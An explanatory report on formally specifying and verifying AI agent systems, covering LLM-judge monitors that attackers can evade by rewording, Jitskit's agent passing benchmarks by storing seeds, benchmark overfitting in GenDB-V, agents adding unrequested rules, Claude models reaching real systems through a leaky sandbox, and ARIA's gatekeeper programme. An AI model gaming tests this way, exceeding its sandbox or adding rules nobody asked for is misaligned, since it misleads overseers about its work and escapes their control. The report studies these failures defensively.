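The rules "refund within 30 days" and "refund if unopened" both fit all four decisions in the table. If a customer returns an opened item after 12 days, the first rule allows the refund and the second forbids it, and the table doesn't show which is right. More decisions would eliminate one of these rules but leave others that give different answers in some future case. Krentsel and colleagues point out more generally that a substitute for human judgement can match every recorded decision and still differ from people on the next one.

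A common response is to ask a second language model. Suppose the shop wants its agents never to email confidential information, and has a model judge each draft:

```
Wanted:     for every email e:   G ( send(e) → not confidential(e) )
Enforced:   for every email e:   G ( send(e) → judge(e) = "not confidential" )
```

A monitor can guarantee the enforced rule, because checking it requires only the judge's answer. But the rule achieves what the shop wanted only if the judge is right about every email it clears. If agents draft 1,000 confidential emails in a year and the judge wrongly clears 2% of them, 20 go out even though the monitor works exactly as designed. An attacker can raise the error rate by trying different wordings until one gets through.

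Adding more judges has limited value because, as Krentsel and colleagues point out, reviewers who work from the same written requirements can all miss the same omission. A judge can still be useful. In the VeriGuard tests, asking a language model about each action was enough to stop every attack. But the shop should treat such a result as a measured rate and keep it separate from the properties it has proved.

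The shop can often specify who makes a decision even when it cannot specify the right one. "No refund on an opened item without a recorded decision by an employee" is an exact rule about a vague question. The shop can also specify the part of a vague requirement that software can observe. For example, it may never define "confidential", but it can use labels to stop an agent that has read one customer's order from emailing another customer.

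Human attention is limited, so the harness needs a rule for when to ask a person. Krentsel and colleagues suggest asking in two situations. The first is when reasonable readings of a rule give different answers, as with the item opened and returned after 12 days. Software can search for such cases before the agent goes live. The second is when a case is unlike anything people have already judged. For example, an agent that has handled thousands of refunds below 100 dollars should ask before its first four-figure one. This second test is itself vague, but the shop could replace it with a simple, exact one by having the agent ask whenever a refund is larger than any a person has approved.

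If nobody is available to answer, Krentsel and colleagues would restrict the agent to reversible actions. A refund is hard to recover once sent, so the shop could reserve the money and send it the next day. Giving people only the rare and difficult cases has a drawback too, because they get less practice and may come to accept whatever the agent recommends. One suggestion is to have them record their own judgement before they see the agent's.

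### Requirements nobody thought to write

In 2026, a story circulated about a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. Lorica (2026) writes in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* that the agent quietly abandoned the requirement to store data. The original account, in *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026), differs in some useful details.

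Jitskit, a system of language-model agents, wrote a key-value store (a database that keeps one value for each key) from a specification and then tried to improve it over many rounds. After about 12 rounds without progress, it reported a sixfold speedup on a standard benchmark. A reviewer who was surprised by the result read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that reads values.

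The benchmark used synthetic values, each computed by a formula from its key and a small seed. The agent had noticed this, so it stored only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value whenever a program requested it. The recomputed bytes were correct, so every check passed. In one of the paper's example specifications, which has a memory limit of 8 GB, 250 million values of 100 bytes each would take 25 GB, but their seeds would take only 4 GB.

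Liu and colleagues say that the agent broke a requirement nobody had written down. Krentsel and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Jitskit, add that few people would think to state that a store must store what its clients supply. But a formal specification would not have needed to mention storage:

```
for every key k and every value v:
    after put(k, v), get(k) returns v until somebody changes or deletes k
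```

There are 2⁸⁰⁰ possible values of 100 bytes and only 2¹²⁸ possible seeds of 16 bytes, so a store that keeps only seeds cannot return every value correctly, and any attempt to prove that it does would fail. The team's example specification requires something similar, that a read return the last value written, but the benchmark tested this only on values that a formula could predict. Much of the fault therefore lies in the tests, and the case is a weaker argument against formal specification than it first appears.

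The same project had a clearer omission. The team asked for a store with an 8 GB memory budget, and the agent produced one that used all 8 GB while idle and ran out of memory within 30 seconds of the test starting. An experienced engineer would have left room for incoming requests, but the specification did not include this requirement. After the team added a field for spare memory, the agent left about 15% free.

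An agent can also exploit whatever its proof does not cover. GenDB-V is a system in which agents write a database engine for one customer and prove that its answers are correct for every database with the same structure. Its developers reported that it ran 22 to 61 times as fast as two established engines. In Database Architects' *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026), Thomas Neumann examined the code and found that the largest gains came from work done while loading the data. A version without most of that preparation was still about three times as fast, partly because the agents had learned the benchmark's scheme for numbering orders.

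The benchmark's order numbers run from 1 to 7, then from 32 to 39, then from 64 to 71, and so on. Order 33 is therefore always in the ninth row, and the engine looks there first. If it finds a different order there, it falls back on a very slow search. With the benchmark's data, the guess never fails. In a real shop, deleting order 5 would move order 33 up to the eighth row, so looking it up would trigger the slow search. The proof guarantees that the answer would still be correct, but it does not cover speed. Jiale Lao, one of GenDB-V's developers, replied that exploiting an accident of the data generator was unfair, and promised to let the agents rely only on properties that the storage creates or the customer declares.

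The refund shop could have the same problem. Suppose its tests confirm each refund by reading the shop's own database, and the shop asks a coding agent to make `issue_refund` faster. The agent could do that by removing the call to the payment service. Every test would still pass, but no customer would get any money. The shop's three rules would hold too, because they only limit refunds. The rules also don't require the money to go to the person who paid.

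Agents can also add requirements that nobody wanted. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of an agent that decides on its own to drop duplicate refund requests without telling anyone. A reviewer should therefore look for rules that nobody asked for as well as for missing ones.

Several defences against omissions take fairly little effort. Liu and colleagues recommend test values that contain hidden randomness, along with tests that restart the store or put it under memory pressure. In Jitskit, a separate agent regularly inspects the code for tricks and adds tests against those it finds. A person should also read the code behind any surprisingly large improvement, since that is how the team discovered the missing data. With these defences in place, Jitskit still produced stores that beat the best existing system on all 18 specifications the team tried, by up to 4.6 times.

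A proof makes this kind of optimisation much safer when people can state the central requirement exactly. Lorica describes lean-zip, a compression program written in Lean. Its main theorem is that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original. Agents repeatedly changed the program to make it faster, and Lean rechecked the proof after each change. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a Rust program, although other libraries were faster. But the theorem does not require the compressed data to be smaller, so a program that left the data unchanged would satisfy it. Separate benchmarks have to measure speed and compression.

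### False assumptions about the environment

In 2026, Claude models entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests because a test environment meant to be isolated had a live internet connection. Krentsel and colleagues conclude that operators should treat isolation as an assumption, verify it before a test starts and keep monitoring it afterwards.

Agents can also interact in ways that a formal model of the system leaves out. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI test had been communicating. A proof that assumes agents are isolated therefore depends on software outside the agents to enforce that isolation.

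### Overload that breaks no rule

Some failures come from the combined behaviour of parts that each work as intended. At Amazon, for example, TLA+ did not help predict slowdowns in which retries add to the load. Brooker and Desai call such failures metastable, meaning that an event such as an overload pushes the system into a bad state and the system stays there after the event has passed. They rank metastable failures among the most important causes of unavailability in cloud systems, and say that these failures do not fit neatly into either the safety or the liveness category.

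The refund shop's harness can cause one. Suppose agents send 60 refunds a minute and the payment service can process 100 calls a minute. The service handles calls in order, including those whose sender has stopped waiting. The harness waits one minute for a reply and then retries, up to three times. If the payment service freezes for three minutes, 60 calls arrive in the first minute, 120 in the second and 180 in the third, because the retries add to the new refunds. When the service recovers, 360 calls are waiting.

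Clearing them would take 3.6 minutes, so replies to new calls also arrive too late. Every refund now produces four calls:

| | Before the freeze | After the freeze |
|---|---|---|
| New refunds per minute | 60 | 60 |
| Calls for each refund | 1 | 4 |
| Calls arriving per minute | 60 | 240 |
| Calls the service can process per minute | 100 | 100 |

The queue grows by 140 calls a minute, although the payment service is working normally again. Because each refund makes four calls, the queue would shrink only if new refunds fell below 25 a minute, even though the service handled 60 easily before the freeze.

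None of this breaks the shop's properties. The keys prevent a second payout, however many retries there are. The service works through the queue in order, so every refund eventually goes out and the liveness property holds, even as the wait grows without limit.

A specification could rule out long, severe slowdowns by setting a deadline for responses, but Newcombe and colleagues thought this unrealistic because Amazon's disks, networks and operating systems cannot guarantee a response time. They also did not want to count every short delay as an error, as a deadline would. Brooker and Desai report that Amazon increasingly runs simulations, some based on its existing TLA+ and P models, to estimate response times under load. They describe these tools as expensive and still at an early stage.

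The shop may still be able to specify a cause of the overload. If the software in front of the payment service limits retries to 10% of new refunds, at most 66 calls arrive each minute, and the backlog from the freeze clears in about six minutes. "Retries never exceed 10% of new refunds" is an ordinary safety property that a monitor can enforce. The limit has to cover all the agents together, including retries that a language model requests after seeing an error. It does not protect against other kinds of overload, and the harness has to pass some failed refunds to a person instead of retrying them. Brooker and Desai note that "retry N times on timeout" is still widely recommended despite its known problems.

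### Can a model of the world support a guarantee?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes proofs about an AI system's effects on the outside world, which is much more ambitious than proving that a harness obeys its rules. Its framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model.

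The specification may involve probabilities. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, a programme description from May 2026, mentions limits on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. One way to write such a limit is:

```
P(harm if the system acts) − P(harm if it does nothing) ≤ ε
```

Here, ε is the extra risk people are willing to accept. Both probabilities come from the world model, so if the model is wrong, a correct proof can still lead to a false conclusion about the world.

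Critics think this problem rules out the most ambitious uses. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world, and that nobody can model the processes behind the most serious threats, such as those in living organisms, accurately enough to support a strong guarantee. Krentsel and colleagues make a related argument about software. A formal description of the world, written to close the model gap, is only another model, and a proof within it cannot show that nothing important is missing. The world also changes, sometimes because of the system itself. Krentsel and colleagues warn that a proof from false assumptions is persuasive but certifies the wrong thing.

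Supporters reply that the guarantee was always relative to a model, and that the model does not have to be exact. It can cover a range of possibilities wide enough to include the truth. For example, if a controller is proven to keep a power grid stable whenever demand is between 30 and 45 gigawatts, nobody has to predict demand precisely. If demand reaches 47 gigawatts, a monitor can detect that the assumption has failed and hand control to a simpler backup system. Ammann's description includes this kind of monitoring, as well as tools that help people audit specifications and assumptions by showing them edge cases.

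Ammann also cites the practical success of HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA. In its tests, formally verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by experts on real systems, including a helicopter that carries people.

These replies are convincing for systems whose important conditions people can list and measure, but weaker for other systems. A monitor detects a false assumption only if it measures the right quantity, and the detection prevents harm only if it comes early enough. Wider ranges make the model safer to rely on but the proof harder, and if the range covers every conceivable event, the only provably safe action may be to do nothing. HACMS showed that verified software can resist attackers, but not that the effects of a new organism can be predicted.

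The critics' argument also has limits, because engineers who use no formal model still make assumptions about the world, usually without writing them down. Krentsel and colleagues accept that formalising assumptions can expose them and narrow the gap between model and world. The impossibility of a perfect model is therefore a good reason to reject absolute guarantees, but not to reject a proof about a firewall or a payment limit. The two sides disagree most about the cases in between, and about whether anyone could build a trustworthy model for the threats that worry them most.

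### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest test of these ideas described here. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists the programme's budget as 59 million pounds. Dalrymple was its first director. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies its actions.

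The programme originally set aside 18 million pounds for specialised machine learning, so that AI systems could write the models and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire these abilities anyway. ARIA stopped selecting teams shortly before applications closed, and later moved the money into tools for modelling and verification.

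Ammann, who now directs the programme, says it also changed direction because timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity and moving to power grids, transport and other physical systems as the tools improve. By May 2026, ARIA had committed all the money for tools but still had some left for applications. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

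Neither Dalrymple nor Ammann presents these changes as a concession to the critics, but the critics' objection is weaker in cybersecurity, because much of the relevant world is software with exact rules. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in late 2025 was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Such a firewall could block many attacks, but it would do little to settle the dispute over world models, because its proof would cover the data passing through the connection and not the power station at the other end.
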